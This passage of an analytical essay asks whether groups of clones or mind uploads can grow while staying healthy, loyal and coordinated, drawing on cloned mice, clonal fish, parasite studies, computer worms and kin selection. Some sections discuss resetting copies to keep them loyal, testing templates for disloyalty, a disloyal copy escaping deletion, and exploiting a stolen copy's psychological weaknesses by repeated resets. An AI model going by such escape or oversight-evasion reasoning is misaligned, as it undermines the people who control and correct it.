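Loewe and Lamatsch (2008), in *Quantifying the threat of extinction from Muller's ratchet*, modelled this process in the Amazon molly, an all-female fish. Its eggs need sperm from a male of a related species to start developing, but they normally expel the male's DNA, so the daughters are clones of their mother.

Their population figure was 316,000 fish. If each fish had an average of 0.1 new harmful mutations and each mutation reduced offspring by 2%, about 2,100 fish would carry no harmful mutations, and accidents would be unlikely to kill all of them soon. With 0.4 new mutations per fish, their best estimate, the formula gives less than a thousandth of a fish. The mutation-free fish would therefore disappear quickly, followed by those with one mutation, and so on.

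Loewe and Lamatsch calculated how soon this could drive the species to extinction, assuming one generation a year. The shortest times, for the most dangerous size of mutation, were as follows:

| New harmful mutations per fish | Shortest time to extinction |
|---|---|
| 1 | about 300 years |
| 0.5 | about 5,000 years |
| 0.1 | about 50,000 years |
| 0.05 | about 200,000 years |
| 0.01 | about 3 million years |

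Their best estimate was that the molly should have died out within a few thousand years, but they put its actual age at 40,000 to 100,000 years. Yet it had about as many embryos as one of the sexual species it came from. They called this mismatch a "genomic decay paradox".

### How a clonal fish has lasted 100,000 years

Ricemeyer, Schaefer and colleagues have since answered the question with a much better set of genomes, in *Gene conversion empowers natural selection in a clonal fish species* (2026). They separated the two sets of chromosomes that every Amazon molly inherits from a single cross between two species at least 100,000 years ago, and compared each set with the living species it came from.

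The molly had accumulated mutations faster than its sexual relatives, as theory predicts, but its genes showed almost no extra damage. One test measures the proportion of mutations that alter a protein, which would be higher in the molly if selection were failing to remove harmful ones. The proportion was almost the same in the clonal and sexual fish.

Ricemeyer and colleagues attribute this to gene conversion, in which a cell copies a stretch of DNA from one chromosome onto the matching stretch of its partner. If a molly has one healthy and one damaged copy of a gene, gene conversion can leave her descendants with two healthy copies or two damaged ones. Descendants with two damaged copies tend to have fewer young, and the mutation disappears with them. Gene conversion therefore creates differences within a clonal species that selection can act on.

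The 19 mollies examined had traces of gene conversion across about 6% of the genome on average, and 20% of the genome was affected in at least one fish. Ordinary recombination, in which chromosomes exchange long sections, was very rare.

The molly is not typical. *Using asexual vertebrates to study genome evolution and animal physiology*, a paper on clonal killifish, notes that asexual lineages tend to accumulate more harmful mutations. Clonal animals can also be vulnerable to parasites that have adapted to them. But the molly shows that clonal reproduction doesn't have to end in genetic collapse within 58 generations, or even 50,000.

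Wakayama's mice had much less opportunity to benefit from selection. There were about 21 per generation, compared with hundreds of thousands of mollies, and their mutation rate was unusually high. Wakayama's team also cloned whichever mice were available, without knowing which had the least damage. A large group of human clones would have more variety to select from, but natural selection would work only if the less healthy clones died young or were not cloned themselves.

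De Novo suggests doing the selection in the laboratory instead, by sequencing every generation and cloning only mice without severe abnormalities. Nobody has tried this over many generations, but the numbers are encouraging. If the larger alterations, which average 1.5 per generation, occurred independently, about 22% of clones would have no new ones. With 21 clones in each generation, the team would have had four or five such mice to choose from. Single-letter changes would still accumulate, although most probably do little harm.

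Wakayama is less optimistic. He told Reuters that his team had no ideas for overcoming the limit, and that researchers needed a fundamentally better way of transferring nuclei.

### Clones of clones and clones of the original

The mouse experiments show a limit on making clones from clones, not on how many clones can be made from one mouse. Wakayama compared repeated cloning to photocopying a picture, then photocopying the photocopy. A thousand photocopies made directly from the original picture would all be equally sharp.

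A laboratory can do the same by freezing cells from the original. The thousandth clone made from those cells has about as many new mutations as the first, because each is only one generation from the original. Researchers have recently cloned black-footed ferrets from the stored cells of an animal that died about 30 years ago, according to Tomma, and Wakayama's group once cloned mice from bodies frozen for 16 years.

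Stored cells run out, which is why the team in Japan wanted to clone its clones. But even a modest supply can produce many clones. At 26 attempts per birth, a million frozen cells would yield about 39,000. If the laboratory then froze a million cells from each of those clones, the next round would produce 1.5 billion, all only two rounds of cloning from the original. A group that wants to grow without deteriorating therefore needs plenty of cells from each donor and enough surrogates.

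A group can also multiply the cells before cloning them. In *Healthy cloned offspring derived from freeze-dried somatic cells*, Wakayama's team made stem-cell lines from dried mouse cells and produced 75 clones from them. Dried cells are easier to store than frozen ones, but drying damages them. Jiji Press' *凍結乾燥細胞からクローン マウスで成功* (2022) gives a success rate of 0.02%, measured from the original dried cells, after up to nine months of storage.

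Even a group that lost its stored cells could become very large before its line failed. The 1,000 clones in the earlier example needed about 23 doublings to reach 8 billion. If every doubling added one generation of cloning, they would reach that number in generation 24, an earlier generation than the one in which the mice's success rate started to fall.

But a human line might fail sooner. The mouse donors were only a few months old, and Tomma quotes Ben Novak, a conservation biotechnologist, explaining that body cells accumulate mutations throughout an animal's life. A human donor would be at least several years old, and probably an adult.

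Other species may also have problems that the mice did not. Cloning has to reset the epigenetic marks on a cell's DNA, which are chemical tags that help determine which genes are active. Errors in these marks didn't get worse from one generation to the next in the mice, but they did in cattle, according to unpublished data described in *Triple Immunoglobulin Gene Knockout Transchromosomic Cattle*, and they severely reduced the embryos' ability to develop. *Epigenetic Drift and the Generational Limit of Serial Somatic Cell Nuclear Transfer* describes pigs cloned to at least the third generation without an obvious loss of efficiency, though that is far fewer rounds than the mice went through.

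For a clone group, DNA damage is a problem of health and record-keeping. It has little to do with loyalty, because clones don't inherit loyalty.

### An upload's file can be exact

Computers also make copying errors, but they can find and correct them. Suppose a storage system gets one bit in a million wrong, and an upload takes up a petabyte, or 8 million billion bits. A single stored copy would then contain about 8 billion errors.

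If the owner keeps three copies and takes the majority value for each bit, a bit comes out wrong only when at least two copies have an error in the same place. That leaves about 24,000 errors in the whole file. With five copies, at least three would have to be wrong in the same place, and the expected number of errors falls to 0.08. These figures assume that errors are independent, but a fault in the copying program could damage every copy in the same way.

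Real storage systems use more efficient methods, but the principle is the same. An upload's owner can therefore make a copy of a copy a thousand times and end up with a file identical to the original. Errors don't build up as they do in Muller's ratchet, because anyone with an intact copy can use it to replace a damaged one. A mistake in the original brain scan would also persist, since error correction only preserves what the scan recorded.

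### A running mind changes

An upload's file stays the same only while nobody runs it. An upload has to form memories to do most kinds of work, and her opinions may change along with them. This change in what copies want as their experiences differ is called value drift. Two copies of a lawyer might start the year with the same politics but disagree by the end of it if one spends the year defending tenants and the other defending landlords.

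No one can measure how fast uploads would drift, because none exist. People's deepest commitments can last a lifetime, though a single event sometimes overturns them. Copies who had similar jobs and spent their time together might change in the same direction, and so differ from the original but not from each other.

Copies could drift apart in their tastes, friendships and skills without threatening the group, provided they stayed willing to follow its decisions. A reader commenting on *Shulman On Superorgs* pointed out that copies who all believe "the individual is paramount" would gain little from sharing that value. But copies who differ about everything else can work together if each puts the group's needs above her own.

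Drift in a copy's loyalty to the group could be very damaging. A copy who stops caring about the group might make as many copies of herself as she can, the same threat that a clan faces from a member who breaks her contract. Selection favours a change of heart that makes an upload more eager to copy herself, whereas it works against mutations in mice that make them less able to reproduce, as mutations usually do.

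### Starting again from a saved state

Shulman's remedy for drift is to keep replacing copies with fresh ones from the same saved file. This is like cloning from the freezer, since every worker has had only a little experience since the original was saved.

How well replacing copies works depends on how long each one runs. Suppose each copy has a 1% chance of losing her loyalty in a year of experience, and a group of a million replaces its members at regular intervals, with the replacements staggered evenly.

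| Time before replacement | Average experience since the saved state | Disloyal copies at any moment |
|---|---|---|
| One hour | 30 minutes | about 1 |
| One day | 12 hours | 14 |
| One month | 2 weeks | about 400 |
| One year | 6 months | about 5,000 |
| Ten years | 5 years | about 48,000 |

The 1% rate is invented, but any small, steady rate would produce a similar pattern. Replacing copies every day instead of every year reduces both the number of disloyal members and the experience copies can use in their work by a factor of 365.

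The table assumes that disloyal copies don't multiply and that the group can still delete them. A disloyal copy would have a strong reason to escape before her run ended. Short runs reduce this risk too, because they leave her less time to plan.

### What the group loses by resetting

Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that a group with one central upload and many short-lived copies could suffer "greatly reduced innovation". The copies would adapt to different tasks, and the group couldn't easily merge what they had learned. The copy with the best average performance across all tasks may be much worse at each task than the copy who specialised in it.

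Suppose ten copies of a lawyer each spend a year on a different branch of law. Each can then do 10 units of work a day in her own branch and 6 in any other. A copy who instead divided the year among all ten branches can do 8 units a day in any of them. With one copy working in each branch, the ten specialists produce 100 units a day, and ten copies of the generalist produce 80. If the group has to use a single specialist as its template, it produces 64, with 10 from her own branch and 6 from each of the other nine.

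The group could solve this by saving all ten specialists, just as Shulman would save a lawyer again once she had read the file. It would keep its 100 units a day and could still delete each worker after an hour. But it would have ten templates instead of one, each shaped by a different year. It would need to test all ten for loyalty, and two of them might disagree about what the group should do next.

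One copy could instead study all ten branches in turn, which would take her ten years. An upload could do this faster. If running ten times as fast requires ten times as much hardware, she could finish within one calendar year on the same amount of hardware as ten copies working at normal speed. This avoids the merging problem for ten subjects, but not for 1,000, which would take her 1,000 years of experience. She also couldn't hurry the clients, courts and experiments she had to learn from, and her values would have ten times as long to drift as those of a copy who studied for only one year.

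Copies can also leave notes for their successors. A lawyer who restarts every morning and needs an hour to read about yesterday's work loses an eighth of an eight-hour day. If the notes grow until they take four hours to read, she loses half. Notes work well for facts and instructions, but much less well for the judgement that a negotiator or surgeon acquires through practice. As the notes get longer, it becomes worthwhile to have one copy learn them thoroughly and then save her as the new template.

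### When templates form a chain

Updating the template keeps learning from being lost, but it brings back the problem seen in the mice, because each template is a changed version of the one before. Although the files are copied exactly, the values inside them may move a little further from the original with every update.

Suppose each new template agrees with the one before on 99% of the questions that matter to the group. Each update looks safe, but if the changes are independent and never reverse, the fiftieth template will agree with the original on only about 61% of those questions.

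The group can guard against gradual drift by keeping the original file and comparing every new template with her, not just with the previous one. It could even run a copy of the original and ask her opinion. But once the difference reaches the group's limit, it must either go back to an earlier template and lose what the later ones learned, or raise the limit and accept that its aims have changed. The original may also be a poor judge of later templates, because a change she sees as disloyalty might be a sensible response to facts she doesn't know.

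Another weakness of testing templates for disloyalty is that a group will find only the changes it thinks to look for. In 2013 Wakayama's team checked the health, lifespan and fertility of its cloned mice and found nothing wrong. The damage was in the DNA sequences, which the team hadn't examined.

### Loyalty or adaptation

A copy group therefore has to choose how much learning to give up to keep its members loyal. If they learn freely, they will become better at their work, but their aims will drift apart. Resetting them often will preserve the aims they started with but slow their adaptation.

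How often a group should reset its copies depends on their jobs. A guard who checks passes gains little from a second year of experience and could do great harm if she became disloyal, so a group would want to reset her often. A researcher may need ten years to make a discovery, which she couldn't do if she were reset every evening. A group could reset its guards and trust its researchers to keep working without resets, but the guards would then have to supervise people whose work they had never had time to understand.

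A group that chose too much loyalty would lose ground to its rivals, though perhaps not quickly. Suppose a group has 90% of the population, and its rivals learn more and therefore grow 1% faster each month. By the share equation, the group would take about 18 years to fall to half the population. If the rivals grew 5% faster each month, it would take under four years. In a trade that hardly changes, learning more might give the rivals no advantage, and a group that reset its members every day could keep its share indefinitely.

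A group that let its copies adapt too much could break up without shrinking. A copy who became a tenants' lawyer and another who became a landlords' lawyer could each found a lineage, and after enough years those lineages might compete as fiercely as strangers. The original would have more copies than ever, but they would no longer act as one group.

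## Whether uniform populations fall to parasites and attackers

Resetting every member to one saved state keeps a group loyal, but it also gives every member the same weaknesses. A disease, fraud or hostile program that defeats one copy can probably defeat them all. Biologists have studied this danger in animals that reproduce without sex, and computer security researchers have argued about a similar danger in software.

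### The Red Queen hypothesis

Evolutionary biologists came to the subject through a puzzle about sex. Lively (2010), in *Antagonistic Coevolution and Sex*, explains it with a population of 100 asexual females and 100 sexual animals, half of them male. If every female has two offspring, the next generation contains 200 asexual animals but only 100 sexual ones, because males bear no young. A clonal line should therefore double relative to its sexual rivals each generation. Lively calculates that a line founded by one animal would replace a sexual population of a million in fewer than 50 generations. Under the share equation with w = 2, a clonal line would similarly take about 40 generations to go from one clone per million rivals to a million clones per rival.

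Most animals and plants nevertheless reproduce sexually, so something must usually stop clonal lines from taking over. According to the Red Queen hypothesis, parasites stop them.

Suppose a host species contains many genetic types, and each strain of a parasite can infect only one of them. The strain that matches the most common type has the most hosts available, so it spreads fastest. Infection then reduces that type, and a rare, mostly uninfected type becomes common. The strain that matches the new type spreads next, and the cycle repeats. The hosts don't become more resistant overall, because each type's advantage lasts only until parasites adapt to it. Biologists call this pattern Red Queen dynamics, after the character in Lewis Carroll's *Through the Looking-Glass* who tells Alice that she must run as fast as she can to stay in the same place.

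A sexual female has varied young, so some are likely to escape the parasite strains common at the time, while a clonal female's young are all as vulnerable as she is. In Lively's computer simulations, an uninfected female had three offspring and an infected female had one. Without parasites, a new clonal line eliminated the sexual population. With parasites, it spread at first and then either died out or rose and fell repeatedly, and the sexual population survived.

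To cancel a clonal line's twofold advantage, parasites must roughly halve its growth. Simulations suggest that they must be common and kill or sterilise their hosts before the hosts reproduce.

### The snails of Lake Alexandrina

The New Zealand mud snail is a good species for testing the hypothesis because it has both sexual and asexual forms, and no snail can switch between them. *The two-fold cost of sex* describes an experiment in which asexual snails increased their share of a mixed population 1.6-fold in one generation. That is consistent with a twofold advantage, because a line that doubles relative to its rivals comes close to doubling its share only when it is very rare. A line that started at 25% of the population, for example, would rise to 40%, a 1.6-fold increase.

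The snails' most important parasite is a worm that lives as an adult in the intestines of ducks. Its eggs leave in the ducks' droppings, and snails swallow them while feeding on algae. The larvae fill the snail's shell and destroy its reproductive organs, so the snail survives but can't breed. The worm completes its life cycle if a duck eats the snail. In some places the worm has sterilised up to 80% of the snails.

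Jokela, Dybdahl and Lively (2009), in *The maintenance of sex, clonal dynamics, and host-parasite coevolution*, tracked the snails of Lake Alexandrina, on the South Island. In 1994 several clonal lines were common there, and they had fewer infections than expected by chance. When the researchers resampled the lake seven to ten years later, lines that had been rare had almost completely replaced the common ones in both habitats studied. The sexual snails persisted throughout.

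The formerly common lines had also become easier to infect, but only for worms from their own lake. If these snails had grown weaker, from a build-up of harmful mutations, for instance, worms from elsewhere should have infected them more easily too. The pattern suggests that the local worms had adapted to the snails they met most often. Lively adds that the newly dominant line was almost free of infection.

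A field study can't rule out every other cause, such as a change in food that favoured the new lines. But Lively reports that he and a colleague saw the same rise in infection and fall in numbers in a laboratory, where they could control the conditions.

Differences between shallow and deep water provide more evidence. The ducks feed mostly in water less than three metres deep, so a worm in a deep-water snail has little chance of reaching a duck. About 90% of the snails near the shore are sexual, compared with under 10% at five to six metres. To check whether shallow-water snails were more prone to infection in general, Lively's team exposed snails from two lakes to worms from both. The shallow-water snails were more vulnerable than the deep-water ones, but only to worms from their own lake.

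These results support a limit on particular clonal lines more than on cloning itself. The common lines were displaced mostly by other clonal lines, and cloning remained the usual way to reproduce in deep water. If copy groups followed the same pattern, no lineage would stay the most common for long, but most people would still be copies of someone.

### Other species give mixed results

*Sex as a strategy against rapidly evolving parasites* reports that in water fleas, which can reproduce with or without sex, sexual offspring resisted a sterilising parasite much better than clonal offspring of the same parents. The difference appeared with parasites that had evolved alongside the parents' generation for just one year. But the paper also cites a study of wild garlic in which sexual reproduction was a disadvantage and selection favoured common types.

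*Evidence for persistent multilocus genotypes of Biomphalaria pfeifferi in a natural population* examined another freshwater snail, in Kenya. Of the snails whose genetic type turned up more than once, 52.4% carried the parasitic worm under study, compared with 19.3% of those whose type was found only once. Types that live longer have more time to catch the worm and are also more likely to turn up twice, so being common may not explain the higher infection rate.

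The prediction was less accurate for gibel carp, a fish that also has sexual and clonal forms. Pakosta, Vetešník and Šimková (2018), in *A Long Temporal Study of Parasitism in Asexual-Sexual Populations of Carassius gibelio*, followed both forms for four years and found similar levels of infection, though the sexual fish had more parasites on their skin and gills in the first and last years.

The hypothesis can account for some of this. It predicts heavy infection only after parasites have adapted to a common line, so a line that is still becoming more common may be healthier than its sexual neighbours. But this delay makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a single survey may be done at the wrong point in the cycle. There is good evidence that being common can become a serious handicap, but not that it always does.

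A group of human clones would face the same danger, and its slow growth would give parasites plenty of time to adapt. But human clones would have doctors, and a treatment that suited one member would probably suit the others.

### What being common does to a takeover

In the share equation, the group kept its 5% advantage no matter how common it became. The evidence from the snails suggests that a type's success can instead depend on how common it is, which is called frequency-dependent selection. The selection is negative when a type does worse as it becomes more common.

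Suppose a group's growth advantage in each period is

s = 0.05 − 0.10p,

where p is its share of the population. While the group is very rare, it grows almost 5% faster than its rivals. At a quarter of the population its lead is 2.5%. At half, the harm from attackers cancels the whole of its original advantage, so its share stops rising. If the group somehow reached 90%, it would grow 4% more slowly than its rivals and shrink back toward half.

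| Share reached, starting from 1% | Periods with a constant 5% advantage | Periods when being common is a handicap |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 49 | 53 |
| 25% | 72 | 87 |
| 40% | 86 | 129 |
| 49% | 93 | 221 |
| 50% | 94 | never |
| 99% | 188 | never |

The two cases look almost the same for the first 50 periods, so rivals watching a small group grow at nearly 5% could not tell from its growth alone whether it would stop at half or replace them.

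A handicap may not stop the group. If the advantage were 0.05 − 0.02p, the group would still be growing 3% faster than its last few rivals, and would reach 99% after about 243 periods. To halt a group, attackers must do enough harm when it makes up nearly the whole population to cancel the advantage it had when it was rare. That would be hard if Shulman is right that loyal copies could be several times more productive at some tasks.

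The equation also assumes that attackers respond at once. Real parasites take time to adapt, so the harm they do depends on how common the group was earlier. A group could therefore grow past half, suffer heavily once its attackers adapted, and fall below half again. The numbers of clonal snails in Lively's simulations rose and fell in this way.

Even a permanent halt at half limits only the group's share, not its numbers.

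### Clonal lines that have spread widely

Some clonal lines have done very well. Asexual lines of the mud snail, for example, have invaded new places, as *Invasive freshwater snails form novel microbial relationships* notes. The snail's ability to survive harsh conditions may help it travel.

The marbled crayfish is a more extreme case. All are female and reproduce without mating, and they are so alike genetically that biologists treat them as a single clone. Aquarium keepers in Germany first noticed the crayfish in the 1990s. Since then people have released it or let it escape into fresh water in Madagascar, Japan and many European countries.

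The marbled crayfish has so far escaped the parasite pressure that the Red Queen hypothesis predicts, probably in part because the clone is so young. The snails' parasitic worms adapted to new lines within ten years, but they already infected that species. The crayfish arrived in places where few parasites had encountered it before. It also descends from a North American species, and North American crayfish usually tolerate crayfish plague, a disease that kills most European crayfish. Where the marbled crayfish carries the plague, the disease harms its rivals more than the clone itself.

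The crayfish still depends on fresh water, food and suitable temperatures, and many animals eat it. The European Union bans people from keeping, selling or releasing it. A parasite may yet adapt to the crayfish, which can't produce varied young by mating.

Canine transmissible venereal tumour has lasted much longer. It is a cancer whose living cells pass between dogs, mostly during mating. Every case descends from a tumour in a single dog that lived thousands of years ago, and the disease now affects dogs around the world.

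The tumour is itself a parasite, so the main threat to it is the immune system of the dogs it infects. Its cells display few of the surface molecules that a body uses to recognise foreign tissue, so it can grow for months. In many healthy dogs the immune system eventually recognises the tumour and shrinks it, but by then it may have spread to another dog. Each dog's immune system has to develop its own defence, which protects the tumour.

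The number of tumours depends on how many dogs there are and how often they mate. Vets can cure most cases with chemotherapy, and the disease has become rare where owners control breeding. The tumour is also no longer uniform, because over thousands of years its cells have accumulated many mutations and split into separate branches. Its long survival shows that one individual's descendants can last without sex, but not whether they could do so without changing.

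An upload would be worse off than the tumour if her attackers could talk to one another, because a criminal who found a way to deceive one copy could tell every other criminal the same day.

### When nearly every computer has the same flaw

Uploads would run on computers, which malware can infect. Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues (2003) argued in *CyberInsecurity* that by relying on Windows, the world had made the same mistake as a farmer who plants only one crop. They reported that Windows made up 94% of the consumer operating systems sold in the United States in 2002, so an attack that worked on one computer would work on most of them.

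Their argument depends on distinguishing chance failures from failures that spread. A spare computer is useful if the main one breaks down by accident, because the spare is unlikely to break at the same moment, but it doesn't help against an attack that can reach both. The same would be true of an upload's saved copies. They would protect her against fires and faulty disks and let her group rebuild after an attack, but each restored copy would have the flaw that the attackers used.

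The trade association that published the report had already warned about Microsoft's dominance during the antitrust case against the company, but it said the seven researchers had reached their conclusions independently. Geer (2003) defended the idea of software monocultures in *Monopoly Considered Harmful*, part of a published exchange about whether they existed. He pointed out that a farmer can keep a monoculture going, but only with ever larger inputs of energy and fertiliser. By analogy, a uniform group of copies might survive by spending more and more on security.

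A computer worm called Slammer, or Sapphire, had illustrated the danger in January of the same year. It was just 376 bytes long and attacked a flaw in Microsoft's database software. Each infected machine sent copies of the worm to random internet addresses as fast as its connection allowed. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) reports that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. The worm infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes, and at least 75,000 machines in total.

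At 8.5 seconds per doubling, a single infected machine would become more than 75,000 in under two and a half minutes. The Slammer worm, also a replicator, took longer because its copies used up the network capacity they needed to spread.

The Slammer worm's traffic led to cancelled flights and failed cash machines, even though the worm had no instructions to destroy or steal anything. Many sites began blocking that traffic within an hour, but by then almost every vulnerable machine was infected. Moore and colleagues warned that less common software wasn't safe either, estimating that a worm as fast as Slammer could infect a population of 20,000 machines in under an hour.

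### Which flaws would belong to one copy group?

A successful attack on computers doesn't necessarily hurt one copy group more than another. Suppose the clans of *The Age of Em* descend from 1,000 different people but all run on the same emulation software. A flaw in that software exposes every clan to attack, however different their minds are, so it doesn't hold back the largest clan in particular.

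Conversely, a single lineage could run on many kinds of hardware and software. Geer and colleagues proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry. A copy group could follow that rule without having any rivals. It could also arrange the same program differently on each machine, so that an attack that depends on one arrangement fails on most of them. CIO Insight's *IT Wrestles with Microsoft Monoculture Myopia* (2006) reports that Microsoft announced a defence of this kind for Windows Vista.

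These methods leave the upload's mind unchanged. If flattery or a certain kind of threat works on her, it works no matter which computer she runs on. Bostrom and Shulman point out that someone with an exact copy of a digital mind could experiment on it to find its psychological weaknesses, perfect an attack, and then use that attack on the entire copy clan.

Suppose that one false story in 10,000 would persuade a lawyer to hand over her employer's files. If a swindler tried one story after another on a human lawyer, she would become suspicious long before he found one that worked. If he stole a copy of an uploaded lawyer, he could restore the copy to its saved state after each attempt. After 30,000 different stories, he would have about a 95% chance of finding one that worked, and that story would probably work on every other copy that started from the same state. Shulman proposed much the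 same procedure for testing loyalty.

Resetting copies protects a group from value drift but makes the group easier to attack. If a group restarts its members every hour, they stay close to the state that the swindler practised on. Copies who have spent years in different jobs would respond less predictably, because one of them might have heard a similar story before.

### Numbers matter as well as shares

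A parasite in a snail population does best by infecting the most common type, but a human attacker may care more about the total number of targets he can reach. If it costs $1 million to find a weakness in one lineage and the attacker gains $10 from each copy he exploits, a lineage is worth attacking if it has more than 100,000 members.

Suppose a group is worth attacking only if it has more than 100,000 members. In a population of a million, a group with half the total is worth attacking, but one with 1% is not. If the population grows to a trillion, a group with 1% has ten billion members, which is 100,000 times the threshold. At that size, having a small share of the population no longer offers much protection.

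Attackers who could deal with only a few targets at a time would still start with the largest. But if attackers had enough money and skill to attack everyone worth attacking, being common would no longer be much of a disadvantage, and the group's advantage would stay closer to the constant 5%. Nobody knows which case is more realistic for uploads.

### One repair for every copy

Being identical also helps with defence. A copy group that finds a flaw in one member can correct the saved file and use the new version for everyone, whereas a snail that survives an infection can't share its resistance with its neighbours.

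Microsoft had issued a repair for the flaw about six months before Slammer spread, which might seem to count against this reply. Geer and colleagues explained why such repairs don't reach everyone. Many ordinary users don't understand them or don't bother with them, and the operators of essential systems hesitate to install anything they haven't tested, since a repair can introduce new faults. Important repairs were also arriving about every six days, faster than most people could keep up with.

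A united copy group would have less trouble repairing its flaws, because it wouldn't have to persuade thousands of separate owners to act. If it replaced its workers every hour, as Shulman suggested, copies of a corrected template could take over all their jobs within an hour. Since the copies would share the same flaws, one repair would work for all of them, whereas a mixed population would have to find and fix the flaws of each lineage separately.

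The repair has to arrive before the attack has done its damage. A worm that doubled every 8.5 seconds would reach a million copies in less than three minutes, so Moore and colleagues concluded that defences against such worms must be automatic. An attack by persuasion would probably be slower. If winning over each copy took ten minutes, and every convert then won over others at the same rate, converting a million copies would take more than three hours. A group that noticed within the first hour would find at most 64 converts.

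Repairing a mind may also be harder than repairing a program. The makers of an upload might see that she was too trusting but not know which connections in her brain to change. They could warn her, train her, or restore a different saved state. Someone would then have to check that she hadn't become too suspicious to do her job. A researcher who had been running for ten years would need the training herself, because training a saved copy wouldn't change her.

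The system that delivers repairs can itself fail. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike accidentally sent its customers a faulty update to software meant to protect their machines, which crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update affected 8.5 million devices. The recommended fix was simple, but TechRadar's *Microsoft believes 8.5 million devices were affected by CrowdStrike update outage* explains that staff had to apply it by hand to each computer unless they could automate it.

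Those 8.5 million devices were less than 1% of all Windows machines. The damage was widespread because many belonged to organisations that provide critical services. Similarly, a copy group making up only 1% of the population could cause a crisis by failing all at once if it included most of the police or power-station operators.

A careful group would test each update on a few members before giving it to the rest. This would lower the risk of spreading a bad repair, but each day of testing would give an attacker another day to exploit the members who hadn't yet received the update.

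### When someone steals a copy

Bostrom and Shulman observe that a set of copies might earn its living from the skills and knowledge its members embody, and that a single act of digital piracy could take away their value. Repairing the copies afterwards would not undo the theft. They add that software piracy can amount to kidnapping when the software is a digital mind.

The best clan of lawyers in an earlier example had a million members, each earning 10.30 a day on hardware that cost 10, which left 300,000 a day for training and other costs. A thief who stole one copy could sell the same skills without paying for training. If he offered lawyers at 10.05, the clan would have to match him, and its daily surplus would fall to 50,000. If a second thief bid the price down to 10, the clan would have nothing left to cover training and other costs.

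The damage depends on how much hardware the thief can use. If he could run only 10,000 copies, he could take about 1% of the clan's work and leave the wage roughly unchanged, but if he could run a million, he could ruin the clan without harming any of its members.

A large group is also harder to guard, because every machine that runs a member holds everything a thief needs to copy it. Suppose each machine has an independent one-in-a-million chance of being robbed in a year. The annual risk of at least one theft is then 0.1% for a group of 1,000 copies and 63% for a group of a million. The risk is greater still if members are free to sell copies of themselves. Bostrom and Shulman suggest that the law might have to restrict such sales, since otherwise nobody would have enough reason to pay for training.

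They also note that conquest could be more profitable in a digital world. Killing a country's human population destroys its economy, but an attacker who deletes or replaces a population of uploads can keep using the hardware. The attacker takes over the losing group's share, so the group has no empty machines to refill from its backups.

Theft, by contrast, can make a copy group multiply faster, even as it leaves the group poorer and less united. The thief makes money by running the stolen lawyer as many times as he can, so there may soon be more copies of her than her own clan would ever have made. They all still belong to her copy group in the sense that they share one original, but they now work for different owners and compete for the same jobs.

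## Whether sameness lets a group grow without losing coordination

Two lawyers in the same clan might each accept a client on the same morning, then discover that one client is suing the other. Although the lawyers want the same thing and would tell each other the truth, neither knew what the other was doing.

A large group can fail to coordinate because its members want different things or because they don't know enough about one another's work. Copies may avoid conflicting goals, but they would still need to learn what the others are doing. Shulman, Dai and Patel expect copies to work together on a scale that people can't manage. Whether they are right depends on which of these problems keeps human groups small.

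### Hamilton's rule

In the 1960s the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours an animal that helps a relative at its own expense. A gene for helping spreads if

r × b > c,

where c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness measures how much likelier the relative is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings, 1/8 for first cousins and 1 for clones.

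If an animal gives up two offspring to help a full sibling, the sibling must gain more than four for a gene for helping to spread. If it helps a clone, any gain above two is enough. Selection can therefore favour a worker who dies childless, provided her clones gain more offspring than she would have had.

Selection here favours what biologists call inclusive fitness. In *Capturing the superorganism*, Gardner and Grafen (2009) define it as an individual's effect on the reproduction of all her relatives, including herself, with each weighted by relatedness. Among clones every weight is 1, so the same outcome is best for all of them.

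### When a group counts as one organism

Gardner and Grafen asked when biologists can treat a whole group as a single organism designed to reproduce. They started by dividing natural selection into two parts:

change in a trait = effect of differences between groups + effect of differences within groups.

An ant that hoards food may leave more offspring than its nestmates while its nest does worse than other nests. Selection within the nest then favours hoarding, while selection between nests opposes it. In a group of clones, there is no selection within the group because the members have no genetic differences for it to act on.

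Gardner and Grafen checked six mathematical links between natural selection and the idea of a group pursuing a goal. One is that if every group already behaves in the best way available, no rare new gene can spread. Another is that if selection has nothing left to change and no new gene could spread, every group must be behaving in the best way available.

| Members of the group | Links that hold |
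|---|---|
| Clones | 6 of 6 |
| Genetically varied, with equal prospects of reproducing | 4 of 6 |
| Genetically varied, and competing to reproduce | 0 of 6 |

Honeybees roughly fit the middle row, because workers police one another's attempts to breed. Such a group can get stuck with a poor arrangement if improving it requires several genes that never occur in the same nest. Clones avoid this problem because one genotype determines what the whole group does.

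The top two rows resemble the dispute between Shulman, who relied on sameness, and Hanson, who relied on enforceable contracts. Sameness has the advantage in the table, but Twyman and Gardner (2026) have since found, in *A formal theory of group-level adaptation for obligate eusociality*, that all six links also hold in colonies where only the queen breeds. This is true whether the queen, the workers or both control the colony's behaviour, though when workers have some control, one link means little unless they are related to the queen. A copy group that made every new member from one approved template would resemble a colony where only the queen breeds.

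The six mathematical links hold for a group of clones of any size, but only because Gardner and Grafen assume that a group's genes fully determine its behaviour. In their model, no message arrives late or gets lost. They also warn that a group can be adapted to a purpose and still achieve it badly.

The human body shows that clonal groups can be very large. Its tens of trillions of cells descend from one fertilised egg, and most leave no descendants outside the body. They still need nerves, hormones and blood to carry information from elsewhere in the body.

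Cooperation among cells also doesn't last without enforcement. *Conflict and conflict resolution in the major transitions*, a 2023 review, concludes that the first multicellular organisms had no internal conflict because their cells were clones, but that conflict probably mattered later. In cancer, for example, a mutation makes one cell differ from the rest, and selection within the body favours it if it divides faster. According to *Applying multilevel selection to understand cancer evolution and progression*, researchers often call such cells "cheaters" and the body's defences "policing". A group of copies would need similar defences against a member whose values had drifted.

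### Why human clones would still disagree

Hamilton's rule describes which genes spread over many generations, not what anybody wants. Cells cooperate because bodies whose cells cooperated left more descendants during hundreds of millions of years of competition with other bodies.

People have no history of living in clonal groups. Identical twins are natural clones, but they have been too rare for selection to have much effect on how people treat a genetic duplicate. Twins are often close, but some vote for different parties or quarrel over inheritances. A clone born 25 years after the original and raised by another family wouldn't even share a childhood with her. Clonal clans might evolve the devotion that Hamilton's rule predicts if they competed for a thousand generations, or about 25,000 years.

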